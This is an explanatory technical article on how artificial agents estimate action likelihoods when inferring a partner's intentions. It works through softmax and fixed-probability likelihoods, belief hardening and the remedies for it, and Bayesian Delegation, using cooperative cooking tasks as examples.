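# Approximating action likelihoods when inferring another agent's intentions

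## Inferring intentions from actions and the probability this requires

Theory-of-mind inference means working out another agent's goals, intentions or beliefs from its actions. People do this all the time, mostly without effort, and designers of robots and other artificial agents want their systems to do it too, so that they can help a partner or at least stay out of the way. For example, one cook in a shared kitchen watches another walk towards a shelf that holds both onions and plates. The walking cook may want an onion for the pot or a plate for a soup that is nearly ready, and the movement so far fits either. The watching cook is the observer, and the walking cook is the actor. The actor's goal is the outcome it wants, such as an onion soup, and its intention is the step it is now pursuing, such as fetching an onion.

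Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the observer what to make of the steps. With i for an intention and a for an observed action, it reads:

P(i | a) ∝ P(a | i) × P(i)

P(i) is the prior, the probability the observer gave intention i before seeing the action. P(a | i) is the action likelihood, the probability that an actor with this intention, in this situation, would take action a. The observer multiplies the two for each intention, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to one. The result for each intention is the posterior, P(i | a), which becomes the prior for the next action.

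Suppose the pot still lacks an onion, so the observer starts with a probability of 0.6 that the actor wants an onion and 0.4 that it wants a plate. A step towards the shelf is equally likely under both intentions, so it doesn't change these beliefs. Then the actor turns left, towards the end of the shelf where the onions lie. The observer puts the probability of that turn at 0.7 if the actor wants an onion and 0.1 if it wants a plate. Multiplying these likelihoods by the earlier beliefs gives 0.42 and 0.04. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.91 for the onion and 0.09 for the plate. Likelihoods of 0.07 and 0.01 would have given the same answer, because only their ratio matters.

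The prior in this example came from looking at the pot. The 0.7 and the 0.1 are invented, but a working system needs a way to get such numbers.

### The cooking task

In *Resonating Minds*, Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021) tested an agent design called HAICA (hierarchical active inference for collaborative agents) in a simulated kitchen modelled on the computer game Overcooked. Two agents share a small grid of squares. At each time step, an agent moves one square up, down, left or right, interacts with whatever it is facing, or waits. Two orders are open at any moment, each for an onion soup or a tomato soup. A soup takes three onions or three tomatoes, from dispensers that never run out. Cooking starts once the third one is in the pot and lasts a fixed number of steps. An agent holding a plate can then take the soup out and carry it to the serving tile. An onion soup earns 20 points and a tomato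 soup earns 15. An episode lasts 400 steps.

The possible goals are the two soups. The intentions are larger than single moves: get an item, drop it on the nearest free counter, interact with a pot, deliver a soup, pass an item using a counter both agents can reach, or wait.

There are five kitchens. In "asymmetric", a barrier separates the agents, who share two pots in the middle. Either agent could do the whole job alone, as in "spacey". In "cramped" and "ring", the agents easily block each other's way. In "forced", one agent can reach only the ingredients and the other only the pots, so they have to hand things over to make soup. Pöppel and colleagues also ran their agents in a salad version to compare them with an inverse-planning method called Bayesian Delegation. There the agents chop lettuce and tomatoes, with only as many of each item as the order needs, and time runs out after 100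 steps. This version has nine scenarios, which combine three kitchens with three kinds of order.

### What a full generative model contains

A full generative model gives the probability of every action under every combination of mental states that the observer considers. For the kitchen, Pöppel and colleagues write the resulting inference about intentions as

P(i | a, o) ∝ Σ_g P(g) × P(i | g) × P(o | i, g) × P(a | i, g, o)

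where g is a goal and o is the situation the observer sees. Reading from the left, the model needs the probability of each soup, the probability of each intention given the soup (a tomato soup never calls for an onion), the probability of the situation given both, and the action likelihood. The sum runs over goals because the observer does not know which soup the actor is making. Recipes and the list of orders go a long way towards supplying the other terms. The action likelihood is harder, since it requires some account of how an actor gets from wanting an onion to moving left.

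This version assumes that the actor knows the kitchen. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) dropped that assumption. In its experiment, people watched an animated student cross a campus in search of lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, one of them behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck, sees the Lebanese truck behind the building, and turns back to eat Korean food. The student was probably hoping for the Mexican truck, which never appears in the scene.

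To arrive at that reading, a model has to include the possible positions and moves, the effect of each move, the cost of a step and the reward at each truck. It also has to include what the student can see from each square, how seeing it changes the student's beliefs, and a planner that turns beliefs and rewards into moves. The full model fitted people's judgements substantially better than a version in which the student always knew where the trucks were, and better than one in which the student's beliefs never changed.

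### The softmax likelihood

The planner's output still has to become a probability. The standard way is the softmax likelihood, also called Boltzmann-rational:

P(a | g) = exp(β Q(a, g)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(a′, g))

Q(a, g) is the actor's expected value if it takes action a now and then pursues g as well as it can. If every step has a cost and the costs stop at the goal, Q is minus the expected total cost of reaching g by starting with a. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the actor picks the best action. The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions available to the actor.

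If the onions are four steps to the actor's left and it can move left, wait or move right, reaching them takes four, five or six steps in total, so Q is −4, −5 or −6. The probabilities of the three actions are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 with β at 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 with β at 2. With β at 0, each is one third. If the plates are four steps to the right, the same calculation with β at 1 gives a leftward move a probability of 0.09 under the plate intention. One move left therefore favours the onion intention by about seven to one, close to the ratio in the first example. With β at 2, the same move favours it by 55 to one. A higher β therefore makes the observer more confident after each informative action, but because β multiplies Q, its value means little unless the units of Q are known.

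In research on theory of mind, this likelihood goes back chiefly to one group. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treated understanding an action as inverting a generative model of a roughly rational agent. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed the idea using the softmax and called it inverse planning, the name it still has. The observer solves the actor's planning problem for each candidate goal, then applies Bayes' rule. They had people judge where small moving circles were heading in simple mazes, and compared the answers with several planning models and with a simple rule that the goal is whatever object the circle last moved towards. The rule and the planning models agree on many paths, so the experiments included paths on which they differ. The rule did not match people's judgments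 best in any of the three experiments.

β can account for only some kinds of suboptimal action. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which presents a later system that uses the same formula, describes the softmax as able to account for unsystematic deviations from the best action, but not for other forms of approximate rationality. The formula fits a cook who occasionally turns the wrong way, but not one who always takes the long way round the counter.

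### Why the full model is expensive

To calculate the probability of one observed action, the observer needs the Q-value of every action the actor could have taken, and finding each Q-value means solving a planning problem. The observer needs a separate set of Q-values for each possible goal or, if the actor may be mistaken about the world, for each combination of goal and belief. With six actions, ten goals and ten possible beliefs, that is 600 values in one situation. If the actor could also be wrong about a second thing, again with ten possibilities, the total is 6,000.

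A person might believe in so many different layouts of a place that no program can go through them all. Pöppel and Kopp (2018), in *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled people finding their way through mazes of 20 by 13 squares. Each of the 260 squares is either wall or open floor, which allows 2^260, or about 1.85 × 10^78, layouts. They instead limited the model to two cases, that the person knows the maze or that the person treats every unseen square as open. Even then, the full model took about 553 times as long per action as the simplest one, though this was still only about 0.04 seconds. The reduced model is fast enough for a small maze, but the multiplication becomes a problem when the possible beliefs can't be reduced so easily.

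Faster computers help little if the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, illustrate this with a procedure needing 2^n operations, which takes 10.5 seconds on an input of size 20 and more than 350 years on one of size 50. A procedure needing n² operations would finish the larger input in 25 milliseconds. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, examine whether the work in goal inference is exponential or polynomial. According to Zeppi and Blokpoel's summary of the result, Bayesian inverse planning is intractable in general but tractable under certain restrictions.

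In the thesis *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel (2010) proved that the three planning models of 2009, which allow the actor one goal at a time, are tractable. If the actor may pursue any number of goals at once, inference becomes NP-hard, so computer scientists generally believe it has no fast general solution. The hardness proof recasts a standard logic problem, whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, as goal inference, with the variables as goals and the clauses as observed actions.

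Inferring goals does not get easier when the observer watches fewer actions, since one action can encode the whole puzzle. It does get easier if one explanation is far more probable than its rivals, or if the actor has only a few goals at once. For the second condition, the later summary also requires that each goal have few possible values, which the thesis does not. This makes sense because the number of combinations depends on both the number of goals and the number of values per goal. Two goals with three values each allow 9 combinations, and ten such goals allow 59,049.

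Inferring which of two soups a cook is making is an easy case under this analysis, but the analysis takes the action likelihoods as part of its input and leaves out the planning needed to compute them. That planning can itself be intractable. Baker and colleagues point out that optimal planning under uncertain beliefs is intractable, so any model of an actor with uncertain beliefs must approximate it.

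Later work has reduced the computation needed for planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) calls the problem "deeply intractable" outside the simplest domains. It models actors who plan only a little way ahead, so the observer extends its guesses about their plans only as new actions arrive. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues say that the computation for a later scheme of this kind scales with the number of goals times the maximum search iterations per step times the number of steps. This is linear in the number of goals, but that number can itself grow very large. In their test game, the observer guesses which word someone is spelling with lettered blocks, and nine to eleven blocks can spell 150 to 800 English words. With their limit of 100 search iterations, 800 words could take 80,000 iterations for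 each observed move. Their observer instead guesses a few likely words from the letters already stacked and discards those that would make the moves irrational.

Limiting the list of alternative actions also saves computation. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model proposes a small set of things the actor might have done instead, and the inference compares only those.

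### Where else the likelihood can come from

An observer can estimate the action likelihood without planning fully for every goal and belief. Approximate planning keeps the softmax but estimates Q with a limited search. A designer can also write rules that score how well each action fits each intention, for instance giving zero to picking up a plate with full hands. Alternatively, the likelihood can be learned from recordings of behaviour or from a planner's estimates. *Who Knows What* (2026) reviews an approach that trains a model on such estimates so that it can make the inference in a single pass. A language model can also generate plausible actions for each candidate goal and compare them with what the actor did, as in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), where the robot needs no optimal policy for each goal. The method that Pöppel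 and colleagues chose for the kitchen needs the least computation. The observer predicts the single action it would take itself under each intention and gives that action a fixed probability.

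## Building the simplest likelihood from one predicted action

This version of the likelihood takes little computation because it needs only one predicted action per intention. Pöppel and colleagues build it mostly from parts their agents already need for their own cooking.

### Listing the intentions and ruling some out

The designer first lists the goals and intentions, and the observer cannot infer one missing from the list. In the kitchen, most intentions have several versions, because an agent can fetch, drop or hand over an onion, a tomato, a plate or a soup.

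For each intention, a short function returns 1 if the situation allows it and 0 if not. An agent that already holds an onion can't pick up a plate, so fetching a plate scores 0. Waiting is always possible, but it gets a fixed score of one divided by the number of intentions, or about 0.08, so that it is the most likely intention only when the agent has nothing useful to do. Dividing each score by the total gives its probability. If an agent with empty hands can only wait or fetch an onion, a tomato or a plate, each of the three fetching intentions gets 0.32 and waiting gets 0.03.

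Similar checks connect intentions to goals, so fetching an onion scores 0 if the goal is tomato soup. The steps in a recipe happen in order without a check to enforce it, because most steps are impossible until an earlier one is complete. For example, an agent can't deliver a soup that nobody has put on a plate.

In their experiments, Pöppel and colleagues used somewhat richer checks than these. The score for going to a pot depended on its distance and how many ingredients it already held. Delivering a soup nobody had ordered got a small score instead of 0, and so did dropping an item the agent could still use. Handing over an item scored less if the other agent's hands were full. The version they tested therefore contains a fair amount of hand-written kitchen knowledge, even though its action likelihood is very simple.

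They describe the checks as part of how an agent chooses its own next intention. Presumably the same checks supply P(o | i, g) and P(i | g) when the agent infers its partner's intention. A check shows whether an intention is possible in a situation, whereas P(o | i, g) is the probability of the situation given the intention. Substituting one for the other does little harm if no intention is much more common than the others, because the situation is the same for every candidate and only the relative sizes of the probabilities matter.

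### Predicting one action per intention

For each intention, the observer predicts one action, written a*. It finds a shortest route from the actor's square to the object that the intention concerns and keeps only the first step. Pöppel and colleagues find routes with A* search (unrelated to the notation a*), a standard algorithm that explores the most promising routes first. If the actor is already facing the onions, a* for fetching an onion is Interact, one of the six actions in the kitchen.

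The agents all use the same search to move around the kitchen, so an agent can predict its partner's moves with the search it already has. The search ignores where other agents are likely to go next. In principle, a* also depends on the goal, but the route to the plates is the same whichever soup the actor is making.

The fixed-probability likelihood is then

P(a | i, g, o) = α if a = a*, and (1 − α) / (|A| − 1) if not

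where |A| is the number of actions. Pöppel and colleagues set α to 0.9. They give only the first half of this formula and don't say how the other actions share the remaining 0.1. The second half assumes that they share it equally, so each of the other five gets 0.02 and a match is 45 times as probable as any particular miss.

Other readings would change the numbers. If each of the other five actions got 0.1, the ratio would be 9, though the six probabilities would then add up to 1.4. If the actor followed the prediction nine times out of ten and otherwise picked at random from all six actions, the ratio would be 55. Pöppel and colleagues have made their code public, so anyone who wants to reproduce the results exactly can check it.

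A designer could also divide the remaining probability unequally among the other actions. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) simulates pairs of agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent knows how much its partner wants to be in each cell. It expects its partner to stay put with a probability that reaches a fixed maximum in the partner's favourite cell, and divides the rest between a step left and a step right according to how much the partner wants to be in the cells on either side. In a kitchen, a rule like this would make a small detour more probable than a senseless move. But the designer would have to specify how attractive each alternative is, which the simplest likelihood is meant to avoid.

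Pöppel and colleagues use α to express how similar the observer assumes the actor is to itself. A designer can also measure α from recordings of an actor with known intentions. If the observer's predictions match seven out of ten steps, α should be about 0.7. With six possible actions, an α of one sixth means the prediction is no better than chance, and below that, a match would count against the intention.

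### Two steps in the kitchen

Suppose the actor's hands are empty and the observer considers three intentions, fetching an onion, a tomato or a plate, each with a starting probability of one third. The plates are to the actor's left, the tomatoes are above it, and the onions are above it and to the left. The search predicts Left for the onion and the plate and Up for the tomato. Up might be an equally good first move towards the onions, but the search returns only one route. The actor moves left. From the new square, the search predicts Up for the onion and the tomato and Left for the plate, and the actor moves up.

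| Intention | First prediction | Likelihood of Left | Belief after Left | Second prediction | Likelihood of Up | Belief after Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion | Left | 0.9 | 0.49 | Up | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| Tomato | Up | 0.02 | 0.01 | Up | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Plate | Left | 0.9 | 0.49 | Left | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first step nearly rules out the tomato as the goal and leaves the onion and the plate equally likely. The second step makes the onion more likely than the plate. The tomato and the plate end up equally likely because the action predicted for each matched one of the two steps.

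To infer the soup instead of the intention, the observer multiplies the same four terms but sums the products over intentions rather than goals.

Suppose both soups are equally likely at first, and an actor making either one is equally likely to be fetching that soup's vegetable or a plate. The step to the left then raises the probability of onion soup from 0.5 to 0.66, and the step up raises it to 0.96. The first step leaves the soup uncertain because an actor fetching a plate could be making either one.

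### Why this amounts to counting matches

In the example, the final beliefs depend only on how many steps each intention predicted. This holds in general. If intention i predicted m_i of the n observed actions, the product of its likelihoods is

α^(m_i) × [(1 − α) / (|A| − 1)]^(n − m_i)

Dividing this by the same expression for a rival intention j leaves the ratio of a match to a miss, raised to the power m_i − m_j. Taking logarithms and adding the starting beliefs gives the log-odds after n actions:

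ln [P(i) / P(j)] = ln [P₀(i) / P₀(j)] + (m_i − m_j) × ln [α(|A| − 1) / (1 − α)]

P₀ is the belief before the first action. When α is 0.9 and there are six actions, the last factor is ln 45, or about 3.81. Apart from the starting beliefs, the observer needs to remember only one whole number for each intention.

If the intentions start equally probable and α is above one sixth, α therefore does not affect which one leads. It does affect the size of the lead. With α at 0.5, a match is only five times as probable as a miss, so the onion would still be the most probable intention in the example, but with a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.96. If the starting beliefs are unequal, α can also change which intention leads. An intention that starts at odds of 20 to one against needs one extra match to take the lead when α is 0.9, and two when α is 0.5.

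The tally also counts every miss the same, however bad it is. In the earlier softmax example, an actor that wanted onions on its left waited with a probability of 0.24 and walked away from them with a probability of 0.09. Under the fixed-probability likelihood, both actions have a probability of 0.02. This likelihood is a softmax likelihood in which the predicted action has a value of 1, every other action has a value of 0, and the rationality parameter is ln 45. The beliefs don't change after an action that every intention predicted or one that none of them predicted.

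### Beliefs that harden

A running tally gives old actions as much weight as recent ones. Suppose the actor takes ten steps that only the onion intention predicts and then decides to fetch a plate instead. The odds in favour of the onion are then 45^10 to one, or about 3.4 × 10^16. It takes ten steps that only the plate intention predicts to make the odds even, and an eleventh to favour the plate. Most intentions in the kitchen last for only a few steps, so this observer would usually report what the actor wanted some time ago.

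Pöppel and colleagues call the problem "disappearing probabilities" and attribute it to rounding errors. Rounding can cause trouble because the smallest positive number in the usual 64-bit format is about 5 × 10^−324. If an intention's probability shrinks by a factor of 45 at every step, it falls below that limit after just under 200 steps. The computer then stores it as exactly 0, and no later evidence can raise it. The standard fix is to store the logarithm of each probability and add instead of multiplying. With this likelihood, the observer could store the match counts instead.

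Logarithms don't help with the actor that changed its mind after ten steps. A computer can easily store a probability of 3 × 10^−17, and the plate would need its eleven steps even in exact arithmetic. An observer that knows the intention will never change is right to be that certain. The problem is the common assumption that intentions never change. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, say that most work on robots inferring human goals treats the goal as constant throughout the collaboration. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, warn that such models can lead to "premature convergence" before the person moves on to the next task.

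The 0-or-1 checks can also rule out an intention permanently if the observer uses its last belief as the next prior. While the actor's hands are empty, the intention to put an onion into the pot scores 0. Its probability then stays at 0 even after the actor picks up an onion, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Using logarithms doesn't help, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An observer that combines strict checks with a running belief therefore needs a way to give probability back to intentions it has ruled out.

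### Flattening the beliefs

Pöppel and colleagues give it back by putting the beliefs through a softmax after each update:

P′(i | a, o) ∝ exp[β × (P(i | a, o) + μ)]

They do the same for goals. β is 2 and μ is 0.1. This β multiplies the observer's beliefs, not the actor's expected values, so it is different from the rationality parameter of the softmax likelihood.

The term μ is meant to keep a useful amount of probability on every option, but it can't do this in the formula as printed. The expression equals exp(βμ) × exp(β × P(i | a, o)), and since exp(βμ) is the same for every intention, it cancels when the observer divides by the sum. The paper describes μ as fixed noise in the text but as "random noise" in the list of settings. If the program draws a separate value for each intention, μ doesn't cancel and instead shifts the beliefs slightly at random. With β at 2, a difference of 0.1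 between two draws changes the odds by a factor of 1.22.

What really protects the unlikely options is the exponential. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so exp(2P) lies between 1 and 7.39. After flattening, no option can be more than 7.39 times as probable as another, and even one that stood at exactly 0 gets a share. With n options, the highest possible belief is

e^β / (e^β + n − 1)

The maximum is 0.88 with two options and about 0.40 with twelve, where the other eleven get 0.05 each. The waiting score of about 0.08 suggests that the kitchen agents had twelve or thirteen intentions. Counting every combination that Pöppel and colleagues list gives sixteen intentions in a kitchen with one pot, which would lower the maximum to 0.33.

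Flattening the probabilities never changes which option is most likely. But their sizes matter as well as their order, because HAICA mixes them into the observer's own beliefs about what to do next.

The same β flattens beliefs much more over twelve intentions than over two goals. With two options and β at 2, flattening barely changes moderate beliefs (0.6 stays at 0.60 and 0.7 becomes 0.69) but lowers 0.9 to 0.83. With twelve options, it shrinks small differences between the beliefs to about a sixth of their size. Suppose the observer is certain of one intention out of twelve and then sees only actions that fit all twelve equally well. Its belief in that intention falls to 0.40 after the first flattening, 0.15 after the second and 0.10 after the third, close to the 0.08 it would assign if it knew nothing.

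A higher β raises the maximum, but it can also increase confidence without new evidence. With two options and β at 4, a belief of 0.6 would rise to 0.69 and then to 0.82 over two steps that carried no information.

### How the last belief carries over

All of this assumes that the flattened belief becomes the prior for the next step, which Pöppel and colleagues don't make clear. Their formula for P(i | a, o) contains P(i | g) and P(g) but no term for the observer's previous belief. They write that an agent uses its last posterior as its prior, but only when describing its beliefs about its own goals and intentions. When they discuss integrating probabilities over time, they imply that beliefs about the partner also carry over, but they don't say whether this happens before or after flattening.

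The results depend on which beliefs the observer carries forward. If it carries forward the flattened beliefs, it ends the onion, tomato and plate example with 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The tomato ranks above the plate, although each predicted one step, because the tomato's match was more recent. If the observer carries forward the unflattened beliefs and flattens only a copy for use elsewhere, it ends with 0.76, 0.12 and 0.12, and its running record becomes as hard to change as it was without flattening. If nothing carries over, the onion and the tomato tie at 0.42, because both predicted the last step and the observer has forgotten the first. The stated purpose of the flattening is an observer that both remembers and adapts quickly. Only the first reading achieves this, so it is probably the intended one.

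### Allowing the intention to switch

A more direct remedy is to drop the assumption that caused the hardening. Suppose that at each step the actor changes its intention with probability H, and that it is equally likely to change to any of the other n − 1. The prior for the next step is then

prior(i) = (1 − H) × P(i) + H × (1 − P(i)) / (n − 1)

and the observer applies Bayes' rule to it as usual. Huang and colleagues use this rule in real time on a robot that helps a person assemble parts, writing κ for the probability of staying with an intention. They also arrange intentions in a tree, in which the person can switch only between intentions that belong to the same higher-level one. For the kitchen, that would mean switching between the steps of one soup more readily than between soups.

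Baker and colleagues had already included a changing goal in one of their inverse-planning models, where the parameter γ is the probability that the actor's goal changes after an action. The goal is fixed when γ is 0, and only the latest action counts when γ is 1. In the first of their maze experiments, this model fitted people's judgments best, with γ at 0.25. In one animation, the moving circle went around a wall instead of through a gap that led straight to goal B, and people concluded that it wasn't going to B. When it later turned towards B, they changed their minds very quickly, which the model explains as a response to the circle switching goals.

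For two options, Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out exactly how much of a belief should survive from one observation to the next. If L is the log-odds after the last observation, the log-odds to carry forward are

ψ = L + ln[(1 − H)/H + e^(−L)] − ln[(1 − H)/H + e^L]

When the observer is unsure and L is close to 0, ψ is roughly (1 − 2H) × L, so a switching probability of 0.05 shrinks the log-odds by about a tenth at each step. As the observer grows more certain, ψ levels off at ln[(1 − H)/H], which is ln 19, or about 2.94, for the same H. The belief carried into the next step therefore never exceeds 0.95, however long the evidence has favored one side.

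Flattening limits the log-odds in a similar way. For two options, it carries forward β × tanh(L/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With β at 2, this is close to L when L is small and levels off at 2. One match moves the log-odds by 3.81, which exceeds the limit of either method, so a single stray action can reverse a two-way belief under both. If the observer is almost sure of the onion and the actor takes one step that only the plate predicts, the plate's probability rises to 0.86 with flattening (0.81 once the observer flattens again) and to 0.70 with switching.

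This is the right conclusion under the switching model. The probability that the actor has switched to the plate and acted as predicted is 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. The probability that it still wants the onion and happened to make this particular wrong move is 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.019. The switch is therefore more than twice as probable. If the observer changes its belief too readily, a designer can lower H. When H is below 1/46, or about 0.022, a single stray action no longer reverses the belief. Lowering α has a similar effect, because it makes wrong moves more probable.

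With twelve options, flattening still lets a single step overturn the belief, but switching does not. Under switching, when the observer is almost certain, each of the eleven rival intentions has a probability below 0.005, so after one contrary step the original intention still has 0.79 and the rival that the step supports has 0.17. A second contrary step raises that rival to 0.90. Steps that fit every intention equally well also weaken the belief much less under switching. Over three such steps, a belief that starts at certainty falls to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, compared with 0.40, 0.15 and 0.10 under flattening.

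Kaufmann and colleagues use two other methods to keep beliefs moderate. One mixes a probability distribution with a uniform one, to limit how strongly an agent's beliefs about its partner shape its beliefs about itself. Without a limit, a weak agent might follow a partner that is confident and wrong. Applied to a running belief, this mixing is equivalent to the switching rule, because giving the uniform distribution a weight of Hn/(n − 1) produces the same prior. The other method is a floor of e^−10 (about 0.000045), which they describe as "preventing overconfidence". The floor requires no assumption about how often intentions change. A rival intention at the floor needs three contrary steps to become the most probable, however far behind it would otherwise have been.

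The table compares the methods for an observer that is as certain as each method allows, with α = 0.9 and six actions. A contrary step is an action that only one intention, a rival, predicts.

| Method | Highest prior, two options | Highest prior, twelve options | Contrary steps until the rival leads, two options | Contrary steps until the rival leads, twelve options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tally, ten matches ahead | almost 1 | almost 1 | 11 | 11 |
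| Floor of e^−10 | 0.99995 | 0.9995 | 3 | 3 |
| Switching with probability 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
| Flattening with β at 2 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |

Of these, the switching rule is the easiest to set sensibly, because H is the probability that the actor changes its intention at each step. If an intention lasts about five steps on average, H should be about 0.2. The flattening with β at 2 has the same ceiling as a switching probability of 0.12 for the two soups and 0.60 for twelve intentions. An actor with a switching probability of 0.60 would rarely finish fetching anything. Pöppel and colleagues report no runs without the flattening or with a different β, so their results don't show whether such rapid forgetting helped or hindered the agents.

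Glaze and colleagues also tested whether people adjust to the rate of change. Participants saw a star and judged which of two triangles had produced it. The true source switched with a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, which participants were not told. They adapted to the different rates, though imperfectly. The switching model described their choices better than a tally with only a leak or only a ceiling.

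Ghose and colleagues use no probabilities for this step. Their robot cooks with a person who may choose any of 30 recipes and switch to another midway. For each recipe, a list of zeros and ones records which actions contribute to it, and a single action that doesn't contribute rules the recipe out. This is the fixed-probability likelihood with α set to 1, except that several actions can count as matches. If no recipe fits everything the person has done, the robot infers that the person has switched. It then drops past actions from its record, starting with those that few recipes share, until the remaining ones and the newest action fit the same recipe.

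This robot detected changes of goal sooner than one that updated its beliefs with a recursive Bayesian filter. The detection rule wasn't the only source of this advantage, because the robot also chose its own actions to make the person's next move more revealing. The rule can be slow when recipes overlap. Someone who gives up on a stew and starts a salad may keep chopping vegetables for a while, and the robot can't detect the change until they do something that doesn't belong in a stew.

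## Likelihoods from planning and from hand-written scores

The fixed-probability likelihood treats all mistakes alike, and when two first moves are equally good, it counts one of them as a mistake. An observer that computes a value for every action avoids both problems but has to do more planning.

### Bayesian Delegation

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed Bayesian Delegation for agents that make a salad together without communicating. The recipe divides into sub-tasks, such as chopping the tomato, chopping the lettuce and delivering the plate. A sub-task is much like an intention in the soup kitchen but larger, because chopping a tomato includes carrying it to the knife.

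An agent considers every possible allocation of agents to sub-tasks, including its own part. With two agents and two sub-tasks, there are four allocations. The agents split the work in two of them and work on the same sub-task in the other two. With three agents and four sub-tasks, there are 64. The agent judges the allocations only by actions that everyone has seen, so it doesn't use its knowledge of what it was just trying to do.

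An allocation starts at zero if it includes a sub-task that nobody can begin yet, such as delivering a salad that is not on a plate. The others start with

P(allocation) ∝ Σ 1 / V(sub-task)

where V is the planner's estimate of the cost of finishing a sub-task from the current situation, and the sum runs over the sub-tasks in the allocation. Suppose each agent could chop the nearer vegetable at a cost of 5 and the farther one at a cost of 10. The allocation in which each takes the nearer one scores 0.4 and the reverse scores 0.2, so the sensible split starts out twice as probable. Wang and colleagues want the rule to favour allocations that take less time, but a sum of reciprocals mostly rewards the quickest sub-task. Costs of 1 and 50 would score 1.02, far more than costs of 5 and 5.

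The costs come from a planning method called bounded real-time dynamic programming, or BRTDP. For a sub-task, the value of action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where C is the cost of the action, T is the probability that it leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the lowest Q-value available there. Each time step costs 1, and moving costs another 0.1. BRTDP keeps a lower and an upper bound on V, simulates runs from the current situation, and tightens the bounds for the situations it passes through. The lower bound starts as the distance between the objects if there were no barriers. The upper bound starts as the length of the shortest paths between them, which leaves out any saving from handing things across a counter. The search ends when the bounds nearly meet or after 100 simulated runs, so it never has to visit most of the situations that could arise.

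Bayesian Delegation then applies the softmax to the negative costs, with a rationality parameter of 1.3, which Wang and colleagues fitted to human judgments. On open floor, waiting adds 1 to the total cost and a step directly away adds 2.2, so a step in the right direction is 3.7 times as probable as waiting and about 17 times as probable as a step away. With the same five actions and α at 0.9, the fixed-probability likelihood would make both ratios 36. If up and left are equally good first moves, the softmax gives each a probability of 0.42, whereas the fixed-probability version gives one 0.9 and the other 0.025.

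For each allocation, the agent multiplies its current belief by the likelihoods of all the agents' latest actions. When a sub-task is completed or a new one becomes possible, it replaces these beliefs with a new prior. This keeps old evidence from accumulating over a whole recipe, but if a partner abandons the tomato for the lettuce halfway, its new actions still have to outweigh the evidence from its work on the tomato.

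Finally, the agent picks the most probable allocation and acts on its own part. If the others have different sub-tasks, it predicts each one's moves as if all the other agents stood still, then plans its best response to those predictions. If it shares a sub-task, it plans as though one controller moved all the agents involved, then carries out its own share of the plan. This joint planning lets agents discover that they can pass a tomato across a counter.

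Planning almost certainly takes most of the running time. Wang and colleagues report about three hours per simulation on one processor core and don't break that figure down, but BRTDP is the only part of the algorithm that involves a search. The agent runs it for every allocation whenever the set of possible sub-tasks changes, and again at every time step to predict the others and choose its own action. For a sub-task that two agents share, the search considers 25 pairs of actions instead of five single ones. The softmax and the update need only a few multiplications per allocation. Even with a likelihood that took less computation, the agent would still have to plan its own action.

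The values also matter for the prior. Pairs of agents that kept the informed prior without updating it finished in 37.6 steps on average, compared with 50.4 for pairs that updated from a uniform prior and 35.3 for pairs that used the full method.

### Comparing the costs of whole plans

Many of the values that BRTDP computes concern actions nobody takes. Research on goal recognition offers a more economical likelihood, which needs only the costs of complete plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, define it for a whole sequence of observed actions O and a goal G:

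Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ(G, O)))

Here c(G, O) is the lowest cost of any plan for G that contains the observed actions in order, and c(G, not O) is the lowest cost of any plan for G that does not. A goal explains the actions well if c(G, O) is at most slightly higher than c(G, not O). The observer need not see every action, because the plan may include others between the observed ones.

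An ordinary planner can find both costs. Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the planning problem that becomes true only once all the observed actions have happened in order. For each goal, they run the planner twice, once to find the lowest-cost plan that ends with this fact true and once to find the lowest-cost plan that ends with it false. Their earlier 2009 method kept only the goals for which the observed actions were part of an optimal plan, so one wasted step could rule out every goal.

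The formula is based on the assumptions that lower-cost plans are more probable and that only two plans matter, the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If four plans for a goal are tied for the lowest cost and only one contains the observed actions, those actions should have a probability of about 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5.

Ramírez and Geffner also tried saving time with a planner that stops at the first plan it finds. In a delivery problem with ten possible goals and 70% of the actions observed, this cut the average time from 607 seconds to 6.3, and the true goal was still always among those ranked most likely. The faster planner did much worse at working out which word someone was spelling with blocks. With 10% of the actions observed, the true word was never among those ranked most likely, whereas with an optimal planner it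 always was. Suboptimal plans are risky because the likelihood depends on the difference between two plan costs, and an error in either cost can be larger than that difference.

### A small example on a grid

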